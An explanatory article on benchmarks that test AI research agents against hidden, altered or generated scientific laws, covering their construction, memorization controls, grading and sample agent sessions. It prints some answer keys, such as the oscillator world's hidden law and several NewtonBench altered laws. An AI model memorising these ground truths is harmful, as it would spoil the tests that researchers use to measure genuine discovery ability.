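# Testing AI research agents against hidden scientific laws: how the benchmarks are built and how open-ended answers are graded

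## What does it mean to test a research agent against a hidden answer?

A hidden-law benchmark tests scientific ability by asking a language model to work out the rule behind an artificial system. Only the people who built the system know the rule. The model runs experiments, studies the results and proposes a law, which the evaluators check against the real one. Researchers started building such tests for language models around 2025, when the models were moving from answering questions about science to doing parts of it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes systems that split a goal into smaller tasks, write and run software, inspect the output and change their plan. A language model that works in steps and uses tools in this way is called an agent.

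An agent's research is hard to grade because research results are normally new and have no answer key. A grader must repeat part of the work or trust somebody's opinion of it. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem about systems such as The AI Scientist, which automates research from the first idea to the written paper. The AI Scientist's evaluators had language models rate the quality of its papers, but a good rating doesn't establish that the system found a true mechanism. Exams on established science do have answer keys. GPQA, for example, is a set of 448 graduate-level questions with a carefully validated key, and current models get over 90% of it right, compared with 65–74% for people with doctorates in the field. But a high score reflects what a model has learned about known science, and is weak evidence of whether it could discover anything.

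A simulated world avoids both problems, at least in principle. A world here is a simulated system with its own hidden law, an equation or program that generates everything the agent can observe. Because the designer wrote the law, the evaluator has a known correct answer, called the ground truth. The designer can also make the law differ from real physics, so that recalling a textbook is not enough. The evaluator can rerun the simulation at any time to produce held-out tests, which are further experiments used only for scoring and never shown to the agent.

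### One session, from prompt to submission

DiscoverPhysics, which came out in May 2026, has 22 worlds. Eleven are public, and the designers keep the other eleven private. One of the public worlds, which they call oscillator, contains two particles on a plane. Particle 1 sits at the origin and never moves. Particle 2 accelerates towards it at a rate of about

0.8 × (p₁ / p₂) × cos(πt / 2) / r

where r is the distance between the particles, t is the time, and p₁ and p₂ are two adjustable numbers, the strength of the source and the inertia of the moving particle. The force weakens as 1/r, more slowly than the 1/r² of ordinary gravity. Stranger still, the cosine changes sign, so attraction turns into repulsion and back again every four units of time.

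The agent sees none of this. Each session opens with a prompt, identical in every world, that casts the model as an expert physicist in a simulated universe and warns that the laws there may differ from ours. The agent then gets some initial trajectories and a short protocol for the particular world, which explains how to write down an experiment and request a fit. In the oscillator world, the agent can set the starting position and velocity of particle 2, the starting time, the measurement times, and p₁ and p₂, whose effects it must work out.

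The agent can run up to sixteen rounds of experiments. In each round it can submit a batch of experiments with up to ten measurement times each, according to *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), a study that ran its own agents on three of the worlds. The simulator moves the particles under the hidden law and returns their positions and velocities at the requested times. In their main runs, Wiemann and colleagues added random error to the positions, at a level of 5% relative to the variation in the particles' motion.

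The agent can also use a fitting tool. The agent writes a candidate law with some coefficients left open, and the tool uses standard least squares to find the values that bring the law closest to the trajectories collected so far. The result appears at the start of the next round. The tool does not propose a law, and a good fit to badly chosen data can mislead.

Wiemann and colleagues describe two sessions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on this world, which differed only in the random seed. In one, the first sweep of experiments showed the moving particle's velocity oscillating. The agent requested much longer measurement times in round two, concluded in round three that the force must depend on time itself, and requested a fit to check. After reading the fit, it submitted the correct law in round four. In the other session, the agent took the early motion for a plain 1/r attraction and then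 measured at very short times. A fit request in round three failed with an error. The agent shortened the times again and submitted the 1/r law in round five, with most of its budget unused.

In the formula, the cosine is still 0.95 at t = 0.2, so anyone who looks only at the first moments will see a nearly steady attraction. The agent's inference was reasonable for the data it had, but it made a mistake in choosing which data to collect. A test that gives everyone the same table of numbers would not have exposed that mistake.

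The submission has two parts, a Python function and a short written explanation. The function takes a starting state and a duration and returns where the particles end up. The agent may leave up to five coefficients open, and the evaluator fits them to the agent's own data before scoring. In a separate session on the oscillator world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a function that included both the cosine and the 1/r force. Its explanation gave the coupling as 0.8 p₁/p₂ and the cycle as four time units.

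The evaluator scores the function and the explanation separately. It runs the function on the held-out tests, whose recorded outcomes contain no noise, and measures how far the predicted positions are from the true ones. GPT-5.5's function had an error of 0.0000, to four decimal places, in all three test cases. A judge, which is a language model (here always Claude Opus 4.6), scores the explanation using a rubric, a list of criteria that a human expert wrote for each world. In the rubric for a world where the force decays exponentially with distance, an agent must identify that decay, get its length scale roughly right and say what p₁ and p₂ do to earn ten points. An agent that finds a steady attraction but mistakes it for an ordinary power law gets four to six. To pass a world, a submission needs a mean squared error below 10% of the variance of the test trajectories and an explanation score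 of at least nine out of ten. The designers require both because a function can predict well even when the explanation is wrong.

In other worlds, the agent can control less. In one, ten invisible particles pull on everything else, and the agent can only release five probes and watch how they drift. In another, it controls a ring of particles by setting two numbers, the ring's radius and its rotation speed. *EvoSCM* (2026), a study of a method for revising causal hypotheses, lists these controls for each type of world. They matter for interpreting the results because an agent cannot isolate a cause it cannot vary.

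Session settings also differ between studies. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* allowed ten rounds instead of the original sixteen, raised the noise from 0.05 to 0.075 and switched off the fitting tool. Its scores and the original ones therefore come from somewhat different tests, even though the worlds have the same names.

### Where the answer key comes from

One way to obtain a research task with a known answer is to simulate it. Another is to withhold a published result and give the agent the data or the question that led to it. Cognitive scientists tried this on people in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). Fourteen subjects received a table of numbers, without labels or a source, and tried to find a law that summarized it. The numbers were the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods. Four subjects found Kepler's third law, that the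 period grows as the 3/2 power of the distance, and a fifth came very close.

Some benchmarks for language models similarly draw their tasks from peer-reviewed papers. These tasks have the advantage of using real scientific problems, which are messy, but the answers are published, so the withheld paper may well have been in a model's training data. Removing the labels from a table of planetary distances is weak protection if the training data included those distances many times.

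An open problem has no answer key. King's own example is Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics, which formed hypotheses about what genes do, chose experiments to distinguish between them and ran those experiments with laboratory robots. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Nobody could check Adam's conclusions against known answers. But Nägele and Marquardt (2025) point out in *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* that an evaluator can compare a theory with new experimental data without knowing the truth. Some problems also have a criterion that any good answer must meet. *EvoSCM* includes runs on materials-design tasks of this type. A candidate battery electrolyte must have a band gap of at least 2 electronvolts, among other requirements, and software estimates whether it does.

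The main difficulty without an answer key is interpreting failure. If an agent makes no headway on an open problem, the agent may be weak, or the problem may be out of reach for anyone with the same tools. A designer who wrote the law can check beforehand that the permitted experiments are enough to find it. The drawback is that the test is artificial. Wiemann and colleagues concede that their worlds are unusual but still designed by humans, with few particles, no faulty instruments and only a little well-behaved noise.

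### From data tables to chosen experiments

Programs that find equations are much older than language models. Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed one called BACON from the 1970s. It searched numerical data for regularities, such as a ratio or product of two quantities that stays constant. If it found none, it could define a new quantity from the old ones and look again. Kepler's third law is one such regularity, since the cube of a planet's distance from the sun divided by the square of its orbital period is the same for every planet. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a version of the program recovered this law and the ideal gas law. The programmers already knew both laws, so they could tell that the program had succeeded. King sees BACON's value instead in showing that part of discovery breaks down into explicit steps that a machine can perform.

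The task of finding a formula that matches a table of numbers is now called symbolic regression. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, brought it closer to a standard test with a set of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures (the journal version appeared in 2020). Their program, which combined neural-network fitting with checks for properties common in physics, such as symmetry, found all 100, while the best earlier public software had found 71. SRBench followed in 2021 with a larger, shared benchmark for comparing methods. Its creators ran 14 methods on hundreds of datasets, as *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) recounts, and Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, have since nearly doubled the number of methods. SRBench also includes the Feynman equations, with 20 more from other textbooks. *Deep symbolic regression for physics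 guided by units constraints* (2023) notes that this set oddly treats constants of nature, such as the speed of light, as inputs that vary from row to row. A bigger limitation for testing a research agent is that the variables and data are provided, so a program never has to decide what to measure.

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (2024) gives the choice of experiments back to the agent. Its 120 tasks take place in a virtual environment where the agent must form hypotheses, run experiments and act on its conclusions. Human scientists found the harder tasks difficult but solvable. Most of the tasks test something broader than finding an equation. In 2025, several groups built benchmarks that offer similar freedom but, like symbolic regression, have a precise target. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) lists three of them: Gravity-Bench, with 16 simulated pairs of orbiting bodies; PhysGym, with 97 physics problems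 whose variable names the designers can mask; and NewtonBench, with 108 altered versions of 12 standard laws. Nägele and Marquardt built an agent for the same kind of investigation and had it return its equation of motion as code that an evaluator could run. It often recovered mechanical systems perfectly. Some of the test systems contained particles that the agent could not observe, and it had to work out how many there were. A model without tools, given only the plots from an equal number of randomly chosen experiments, could not find the law. Because that comparison removes both the tools and the choice of experiments, it does not show which mattered more. DiscoverPhysics, which also hides particles in some of its worlds, grades a written explanation as well as the predictions. Unsatz, from November 2026, puts a price on every experiment and uses a generator to write new worlds from private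 seeds.

In all of these law-discovery benchmarks, the agent starts out knowing that there is something to discover. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds that information. Its agents enter a simulated room with balls and boxes and are invited to explore. In fourteen of the fifteen scenes, one physical law differs from ours, and the fifteenth scene is ordinary. Of twelve models, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered any of the altered laws with adequate experimental support, in 16.7% of its runs. With an explicit task and a clue about the scene, its rate rose to 28.6%. The task and the clue were added together, so the experiment does not separate the difficulty of noticing that something is odd from the difficulty of knowing where to look. In one scene, a force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object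 suspends the force for a while. GPT-6 Astra postponed a planned collision test to find out why the ball had started moving again. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, recorded a similar restart but continued with its plan.

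## How do designers hide a law that the agent cannot simply recall?

Textbook laws make poor targets because a language model can often write them down without any data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues measured this for AI Feynman, a set of equations from Feynman's lectures. They told ten OpenAI models which quantity to predict and gave the name, units and typical range of each input, but no measurements. On average, the models could produce 58.8% of the formulas, and GPT-6 could produce 76.0%. If an agent runs experiments on one of these problems and submits the right law, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent inferred the law from the results or recalled it.

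### Rearranged and invented equations

The simplest way to disguise a law is to solve it for a different variable. Shojaee and colleagues did this for 111 of the problems in LLM-SRBench, a benchmark from 2025. One of them starts from the average energy stored in a driven oscillator,

E = ¼ m x² (ω² + ω₀²)

where m is the mass, x the amplitude, ω the driving frequency and ω₀ the natural frequency. The solver has to find the mass instead, which is m = 4E / [x² (ω² + ω₀²)]. Few textbooks print that version, but anyone who remembers the original can reach it with a line of algebra.

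Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, checked how well the laws were disguised by giving five newer models the problem descriptions without the data. These models got 29% to 35% right, whereas three older models got 2% to 7% in the original tests. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the oscillator problem by deriving the energy formula from basic mechanics and rearranging it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the increase to better reasoning, but the best of the five was GPT-4.1, which they class as a non-reasoning model, so broader knowledge may explain part of the increase.

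For the other 128 problems in LLM-SRBench, an algorithm generated new equations. A model cannot recall these, and designers can produce them in bulk (another benchmark, PhysSymbol, has 5,000 problems). But the equations may not resemble anything in nature. Real laws have consistent units and sensible behaviour at extremes, and scientists use those properties to narrow the search. A solver that does well on arbitrary equations may not be good at using those properties.

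A third option is to use real laws so obscure that models are unlikely to know them, but very few are available. Zheng and colleagues list two benchmarks of this type, one with four problems and the other with five.

Benchmark designers describe a three-way trade-off between scientific relevance, scale and resistance to memorization. Obscure laws are relevant and hard to recall, but there are few of them. Rearranged versions of known laws are relevant and plentiful, but an agent may be able to recall them. Invented equations are plentiful and new, but they are not scientifically relevant.

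### Altered laws

NewtonBench is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to get all three at once. They took 12 standard laws, including Coulomb's law, Snell's law and Hooke's law, and changed the mathematics. A program stores each law as an expression tree, a diagram of the calculation in which the variables and numbers are the leaves and the operations join them. For Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

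the tree has a division at the top. On one side is the product of G and the two masses, and on the other is r raised to the power 2. A mutation changes one of the operations or numbers. Replacing the 2 with 1.5 gives

F = G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5

The constant has to change as well. Newton's G has units of N·m²/kg², so keeping it would make the new formula give an answer in newtons times the square root of a metre, which is not a unit of force. G′ therefore has units of N·m^1.5/kg². The designers chose only laws that contain a constant because its units can be adjusted in this way.

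In this world, doubling the distance divides the force by 2^1.5, or about 2.83, instead of 4. In one session in the paper, GPT-4.1 set both masses to 2 and measured a force of 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 4 and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8, a ratio of 2.83. It still submitted an inverse-square law. In another session, where it could run Python, GPT-4.1 compared the inverse-square prediction with its data, found a mismatch, searched over possible exponents and arrived at 1.5.

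NewtonBench makes an easy law by applying one or two mutations to the original, a medium law by applying one or two more, and a hard law by applying another one or two. For example, the easy r^1.5 law becomes G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 at medium difficulty and G′(m₁+m₂)²/r^1.5 at hard. Each of the 12 original laws has three such sequences of easy, medium and hard versions, which gives 108 altered laws. Three of the researchers curated them, and they did not allow a mutation to introduce a variable, make the law simpler or just reverse the previous mutation.

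The designers then put each law into three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses the inputs and sees the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is one step in a longer calculation. For instance, an agent studying the speed of sound sees only how long an echo takes to return from a wall. It has to calculate the speed v from the distance d and the time t, using the known relation t = 2d/v.

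When Zheng and colleagues withheld all data, every model scored zero on the altered laws, which is good evidence that models can't solve them by recall alone. Recall could still help, because a model that knows the original law already has the right variables and a formula close to the answer.

The published list of laws has two problems. First, five of the nine versions of Fourier's law, which describes heat flow through a material, have inconsistent units, although Zheng and colleagues state that all their altered laws have consistent ones. These five contain the sum A + ΔT, which adds an area to a temperature difference, and no constant in front of the sum can fix that. Second, the paper prints all 108 laws, and Huang and colleagues quote the r^1.5 version in their introduction, so a model trained on these papers could recall the altered laws too.

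### Worlds written by hand

DiscoverPhysics uses hand-written worlds and keeps half of them private. If a future model did much better on the public worlds than on private ones of similar difficulty, leaked answers would be a likely explanation. Hand-written worlds can also include features that no mutation of a textbook formula will produce, such as the invisible particles and the reversing force. But each world needs its own simulation and rubric, which take work to build, so the set is small and slow to replace.

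### New terms in published formulas

Huang and colleagues start from current research instead of textbooks. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, covers 118 problems in six disciplines, with about 8 million data points and formulas from 381 papers. In one half, SciLaws-Real, agents use the real data to try to improve on the published formulas. In the other half, SciLaws-Parallel, each problem has a simulator whose hidden law is a published formula with a structural change. For example, they took a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake and added a term for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves travel.

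To construct a hidden law, Huang and colleagues first fit each published formula for a problem to the real data and look at the residuals, the differences between formula and measurement. They prefer the formula whose residuals show the least pattern, even if another has a smaller total error. Several language-model agents then propose variants of it. Automatic checks remove variants that fit badly, violate known scientific constraints or don't run, and a judge picks one of the rest for its simplicity, plausibility and consistency with the source problem.

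They also take the noise from the real data. After fitting the new law's coefficients, they split the residuals into a systematic part, which makes the law consistently too high or too low in some regions, and the remaining scatter. They estimate the systematic part by averaging over neighbouring data points, and subtract it. Otherwise the simulator would on average follow the hidden law plus an unknown curve, and the answer key would be wrong. When the agent requests a measurement, the simulator calculates the law's value and adds a scatter value drawn from real data points near that input.

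Some real data are so noisy that nobody could find the law with a limited number of measurements. In those cases, the designers multiply the scatter by a factor

α = min(1, √(V / 9S))

where V is the variance of the law's output and S is the variance of the scatter. With V = 9 and S = 4, α is 0.5. Halving the scatter cuts its variance to 1, so the law accounts for 9 parts in 10 of the total. The factor never exceeds 1, which means that the designers only ever reduce noise.

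This design comes closest to real research problems, but it takes a lot of human work, because people had to check variables, formulas and data splits against the papers. The hidden laws may also be less new than they look. Seismologists already use absorption terms in other ground-motion formulas, so a model could know both the published formula and the added term, even if nobody had combined them in exactly this way.

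### Worlds generated from private seeds

Unsatz generates individual laws automatically. Ji and colleagues built generators for 20 domains, such as ecology, chemical kinetics and networks. A seed, the starting number for the random choices, determines each world, and the evaluator keeps the seeds secret. In five domains, the generator first draws a random graph of which variables affect which. It then writes each equation as a sum of one to four products, built from a fixed set of response functions such as powers, exponentials and saturation curves. In other domains, the generator fills in a template. An ecology world, for example, always has populations feeding on hidden resources, but the form of the response varies.

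A random generator could produce a famous law by accident. In twelve domains, and in some additional knowledge-transfer problems, the program therefore compares each candidate with 300 named laws and discards any match. The comparison ignores coefficients and variable names, so a predator–prey model with different ones would still count as a match.

The filter rarely rejects a draw, because the generators rarely produce a known law. Ji and colleagues calculated that the kinetics generator has about a 1 in 22 million chance of producing the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey equations. This is the product of the chances that it draws exactly two variables (0.333), leaves out any switching term (0.6) and writes the right pair of equations (2.27 × 10⁻⁷). The chance of producing any of the library's 123 two-equation laws is about 1 in 18,000. Matches are more common among static relations, where one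 short formula can be the entire law, and about 1 draw in 250 from those generators matches a named law.

Eight domains have no automatic filter. For six of them, the researchers later compared the worlds they used with 70 named models and found no match. Neither the filter nor this later comparison covers the four worlds based on random jumps.

Ji and colleagues plan to release the seeds of the 80 worlds in their study. Those worlds will then no longer be secret, but the generators can produce new ones for the next test.

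### Does any design escape the trade-off?

NewtonBench escapes it only under a generous definition of relevance. Zheng and colleagues count a problem as relevant if it derives from a real law, and all of theirs do. But the derivation can wander a long way. The law for heating an object, Q = mcΔT, has this as one of its hard versions:

Q = log(m^2.5 c′) · exp(−ΔT²)

Here the heat needed falls towards zero as the temperature change grows. The formula is derived from a real law, but it is about as arbitrary as an invented equation. The r^1.5 gravity law is still recognizable physics, but it is also much closer to a law that models can recall. Each mutation along the chain gives up some relevance for more resistance to recall, so the trade-off remains within the benchmark.

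SciLaws-Parallel has a better claim to relevance because both the starting formula and the noise come from real measurements, but it is hard to enlarge. Agents could easily propose variants of an existing problem, but a new problem requires more papers, data and checking. Unsatz can grow without limit and gives agents little to recall. Its equations are invented, which weakens its claim to relevance, although the templates and realistic complications such as hidden variables and distorted sensors reduce this problem.

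Resistance to memorization can also fade over time. Rearranged equations worked against older models but not newer ones, and any fixed list of laws becomes training data once published. Of these designs, Unsatz addresses this problem most convincingly because its evaluators can replace every world for each new model.

### How much do models remember?

Huang and colleagues tested whether models could recall the research formulas in all 118 problems, using the same data-free method that they used on AI Feynman. The model receives a description of the target and the inputs, and has five attempts to write the standard formula as a Python function. GPT-4.1 judges whether each attempt has the same structure as the best published formula, ignoring the coefficients. If at least three attempts match, the model counts as having recalled the formula.

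All fourteen models in the audit recalled the formula for 11 of the problems. Some but not all recalled it for another 61, and none recalled it for the remaining 46. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall rate, 44.1%.

These counts may be too high or too low. The 11 universally recalled formulas include the scaling of metabolism with body size and of city properties with population, both power laws that a scientist might guess without having memorized them. Recall could also be undercounted, because the models are prompted for the most commonly cited formula but the judge compares their answers with the best-performing one. When Huang and colleagues also accepted other published formulas that fit well, the overall recall rate rose by 0.54 percentage points. But only 16 of the 118 problems had more than one such formula, so the rate could not have changed much. A model may also fail to produce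 a formula from a description but recognize it after seeing a plot of the data.

In SciLaws-Parallel, the hidden law is the published formula plus something new. Agents recovered at least the published part in 92% of runs on the 11 problems that every model had recalled in the audit, and in 61% of runs on the 46 that no model had recalled. They recovered the full hidden law in 12–13% of runs in each of the three groups. The Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, is an extreme case: all fourteen models found the published form, but none found the complete altered law.

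Memory therefore seems to help agents find the familiar part of a law but not the new part. It may even hinder them, by leading them to stop too early when they recognize a formula. Among runs that found the published form, about one in seven went on to find the full law when every model knew the formula, compared with about one in five when none did. But every model knew the formula in only 11 problems, and the terms added to those formulas may be harder to detect.

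The results on SciLaws-Real follow a similar pattern. On the problems that every model recalled, 49% of submissions performed about as well as the best published formula and 12% beat it. On the problems that no model recalled, 16% matched it and 36% beat it. For example, GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula for how gravity varies with latitude and tied with it. On a problem about chiller efficiency, it had no formula to recall and fitted a new one that beat the published reference.

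### Separating recall from inference

An audit measures what a model knows before the experiment. Designers can also run the same investigation several times, changing only what the agent can draw on.

*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) removes information about the problem in stages. At level 1, the agent gets a full description of the physical situation, an explanation of each variable and ordinary variable names. Level 2 removes the description, and level 3 also removes the explanations. Level 4 replaces the names as well, so mass and velocity become var_1 and var_2. The equation is the same at all four levels. An agent that sees "length" and "gravity" in a description of a pendulum can write down the equation from memory, but it has to experiment if it sees only two anonymous variables.

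A drop in success from level 1 to level 4 shows how much the agent relied on the description, but it does not isolate the effect of memory. All 97 problems come from an existing set in which the solver is supposed to derive the answer from physical principles, and at level 1 an agent could do that without having seen the problem before. Level 4 removes the information needed to derive the law as well as the cue to recall it. The laws are also unaltered, so an agent may recognize a familiar formula from the pattern of the numbers alone.

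In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) keep the description fixed and change the law. Each of their 44 topics has an original and an altered version, with the same inputs, ranges and instructions. They checked that the original equation fails as a predictor in the altered world, and that the altered equation fails in the original one. An agent works on each version under three conditions: with no data, with a fixed set of observations (four in the main tests), and with experiments it chooses itself.

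The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on 20 historical laws when it had no candidate formulas to choose from. "Accurate" means every hidden test prediction was within tolerance, and "exact" means the formula was also correct.

| Data available | Original law, accurate | Original law, exact | Altered law, accurate | Altered law, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 36.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Four preset observations | 100% | 66.7% | 20.0% | 0% |
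| Agent's own experiments | 100% | 63.3% | 95.0% | 1.7% |

The top row is close to a pure measure of prior knowledge. Without seeing either system, the agent predicts the original correctly more than half the time and the altered one never. The next row shows how prior knowledge makes up for scarce data, since four observations are enough to confirm a formula the agent already has in mind but far too few to find an unfamiliar one.

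Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar knowledge hurts performance once the law has changed. The bottom row only partly supports this for the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. When it could experiment freely, it predicted the altered systems almost as well as the originals. It rarely wrote the altered law in its exact form, but it also missed the exact form of the original law in more than a third of runs. Weaker models had a larger gap in prediction accuracy. GPT-5.6 Terra made accurate predictions in 75% of runs on the original laws and 35% on the altered ones.

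Even that gap might not come from misleading knowledge. Some of the alterations add correction terms to the original law, so the altered laws are more complicated as well as less familiar. NewtonBench has the same problem, since its rules require mutations to increase complexity. A fairer comparison would use an equally complicated law that doesn't resemble a famous one.

SciGame also includes 24 topics from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs, so these relations should be new to every model even without alteration. But GPT-6 Astra, given no data, made accurate predictions for the original versions in 23.6% of runs, though it never matched the exact formula. A date filter is weaker protection than it appears, because a recently published relation can still follow from older physics, or at least be easy to approximate from it.

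### Do altered laws penalize sound knowledge?

One could object that benchmarks with altered laws penalize agents for relying on knowledge that is useful in real research. A physicist who sees two masses attracting each other has excellent reason to expect an inverse-square law, because centuries of evidence support it, and that expectation saves time. On these benchmarks, an agent that trusts well-established physics would score lower than one that ignores it, even though the first would be the better colleague.

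I think the objection fails when the agent has clear evidence against the familiar law.

The NewtonBench prompt includes a warning that the laws of this universe may differ from ours, and the measurements in the main tests contain no noise. Even so, GPT-4.1 submitted a law that requires a force ratio of 4 when the ratio in its data was 2.83. In another of Zheng and colleagues' sessions, Gemini 2.5 Flash investigated a world where heat depends on the specific heat c to the power 2.5. Its own calculations ruled out Q = mcΔT and several simple variations, but it still submitted Q = mcΔT on the grounds that this was the universally recognized law. In a separate session without the code tool, the same model found the correct exponent.

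The objection is stronger when data are scarce. Many formulas fit four observations, and choosing the one that has worked before is reasonable, so the 20% in the middle row of the SciGame table is poor evidence of bad reasoning. The objection is also stronger when an alteration breaks a general principle and not just a particular law. An agent that refuses to add an area to a temperature is applying a rule that holds throughout physics, and a warning that the laws may differ hardly prepares it for a world where units no longer matter.

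SciLaws-Parallel partly avoids the problem because the familiar formula is incomplete instead of wrong. The agent can recall the published form but must work out the rest from the data. In Unsatz, famous laws are mostly irrelevant, but agents still try them. In 449 of 717 investigations, the agent wrote at least one program that matched a textbook model under a loose comparison. In 360 of those, it fitted such a program but finished with something else, which is roughly how a scientist would treat a first guess. Only 2 of the 34 final programs that kept a nonlinear textbook model passed.

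Ji and colleagues also tested whether agents can use prior knowledge that did not come from training data. They hid the same mechanism in two generated worlds and gave some agents the correct program for the first world before they investigated the second. Those agents solved the second world in 10 of 36 attempts, compared with 4 of 35 for agents without the program. In a control world that did not share the mechanism, the program made almost no difference, with 2 successes against 1. The numbers are small, but this design rewards agents for applying knowledge where it holds, which a test built only on altered laws cannot do.

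## How does the agent investigate, and how do designers know the law can be found?

An agent that cannot recall a law has to work it out from experiments. Unlike a symbolic-regression program, which is given its data, the agent can fail by collecting data that don't reveal the law.

Suppose an agent is studying the attraction between two masses, and the masses have been equal in every experiment so far. Two laws fit the results exactly:

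F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F = G (m₁² + m₂²) / 2r²

If both masses equal m, both laws give G m²/r², so further experiments with equal masses cannot distinguish them, however precise. A single experiment with masses of 1 and 3 at a distance of 1 can, because the first law predicts a force of 3G and the second 5G.

A law is identifiable if the available data can distinguish it from other candidate laws. The law in this example is not identifiable from the data collected so far. It becomes identifiable once the agent tries unequal masses, but if the apparatus only accepts equal ones, the agent cannot identify the law however many experiments it runs.

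A similar confusion appears in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), which studies an agent that learns scientific models from few experiments. In one simulated enzyme reaction, the true rate grows without limit as a power of the concentration. After 15 experiments, the agent proposed a rate that levels off at high concentrations. The two laws are almost the same far below the levelling-off point, but over the full test range the agent's error was more than twice the pass mark. Murphy also points out that watching a system with hidden variables is usually not enough to identify its mechanism, so an investigator has to disturb the system and see how it responds.

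### Choosing when to look

In the simplest kind of investigation, the agent chooses only when to observe. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) simulates pairs of orbiting stars and lets agents request the stars' positions at up to 100 moments, ten at a time. The agent can't move the stars or change their masses, and it must answer a question about them, such as one star's maximum speed. In three scenarios, gravity weakens with distance r as r^(2+α) instead of r², and the agent has to find α.

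When the agent observes matters a lot in these tasks. On one very elongated orbit, the stars spend only 0.2% of their time near their closest approach. A hundred evenly spaced observations gave an estimate of the closest distance that was off by 70%, whereas 50 well-planned ones can get within 2%. For the exponent α, the estimate was off by over 1,000% with a hundred evenly spaced observations and by 1.7% with 70 planned ones.

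Koblischke and colleagues wrote an expert solution for every task, both to confirm that the tasks are solvable and to set the tolerances. An answer must be within 5% of the true value on tasks where evenly spaced observations work well, and the tolerance rises to as much as 70% where they work badly.

The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort, solved 49.4% of the tasks with the 100-observation limit and 73.9% when it had the full table of positions. The real gap is probably larger, because answers from the full table always had to be within 5% of the correct value. The agents also left most of their 100 observations unused. On average, o4-mini made 33 and GPT-4o made 12. Koblischke and colleagues found that agents tended to stop at the first plausible answer instead of checking it.

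Two runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much planning can matter. In both, the agent made 40 observations to find a star's top speed. In the first run, it noted when the star was moving fastest, looked more closely around those times and got within 2% of the true value. In the second, it kept no record of those times. Its speed estimates rose as it shortened the interval between observations, but only because the estimates were becoming more accurate. The agent mistook the rise for a sign that it was nearing the peak, concentrated on a slow part of the orbit and ended up 45% off.

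These models are from 2024 and 2025. Unspent budget seems to be less of a problem in Unsatz, the 2026 benchmark with generated worlds. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 spent an average of 90% of their budgets, close to GPT-6 Astra's 93%, but solved only about a third as many worlds.

### What an agent can buy in Unsatz

Unsatz gives agents many more kinds of experiment, each of which uses part of a budget. In one of its ecology worlds, the prompt describes two measured populations, an adjustable nutrient feed and a budget of 243 units, but not the two hidden resources that drive the system. Each resource feeds one population and the other population uses it up, so the populations compete only through the resources.

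Ecology worlds offer all seven types of experiment. The prices below are the ranges across the four ecology worlds that Ji and colleagues used.

| Experiment | What the agent does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Watches the system from its usual starting point | 1–2 |
| New starting values | Sets the starting populations within an ordinary range | 2–4 |
| Impulse | Suddenly changes a population during the run | 4–6 |
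| Changed input | Sets a different feed rate | 4–10 |
| Clamp | Holds a population at a fixed value for a while | 6–9 |
| Probe | Starts from a wider range, or runs up to three times as long | 10–14 |
| Assay | Reads the exact value of one hidden state at one moment | 15–40 |

Each type helps with a different question. If the agent holds one population fixed, the first can no longer react to the second, so its effect on the second is easier to see. A long run reveals slow changes, such as a resource running out. Assays can also show how many hidden states there are. If a world has two and the agent requests a third, it gets no value, but the request still counts against its budget.

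In nine of the 20 domains, a world can have up to two decoy measurement channels, which contain only noise or a transformed or delayed copy of a real signal. The prompt warns that some channels may be uninformative but doesn't identify them. Agents mostly ignored the warning, and 115 of the 127 final programs for worlds with decoys included a prediction for at least one. In one ecology world, DeepSeek used every hidden state in its programs to reproduce a decoy that was a delayed copy of the second population, which left none to represent the resources.

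The agent writes each hypothesis as a program with up to 16 unknown coefficients, and a shared fitting routine finds their values. The fitter minimizes the training error, which is the average of

((predicted − measured) / s)²

over all the data the agent has bought. Here s is the typical size of each channel's variation, so that large and small signals count equally. The fitter caps the error on any single point, tries six sets of starting values and keeps the best result. Agents can't run code of their own. Because every agent's coefficients come from the same fitter, an agent doesn't lose points for being bad at curve fitting.

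The training error is also the agent's only numerical feedback on a hypothesis, and it can mislead. In the same ecology session, DeepSeek revised its program and cut the training error by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest feed rate, the revised equation for the second population b was

db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

If b is below 0.97, the first term dominates and the population shrinks, while above 0.97 it grows without limit. The low-feed experiments DeepSeek had run never reached 0.97, so they did not reveal the problem. An ordinary experiment could have exposed it, because ecology worlds let agents start a population at up to 1.25. From there, the equation reaches infinity in about 3.5 time units, less than half the length of a standard run.

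### How Unsatz checks that a world is solvable

Before Ji and colleagues admit a world to the benchmark, they test it with a program that has access to the hidden law. The program buys sets of 8 to 60 experiments at the normal prices and fits the true structure to each set, under three draws of random noise. It measures the error on the hidden tests as a fraction of the system's own variation. An agent passes if its error is below 0.1 on the worst group of tests, but this check uses a slightly stricter threshold of 0.08. The world's reference cost is the price of the cheapest set that meets the stricter threshold in all three draws.

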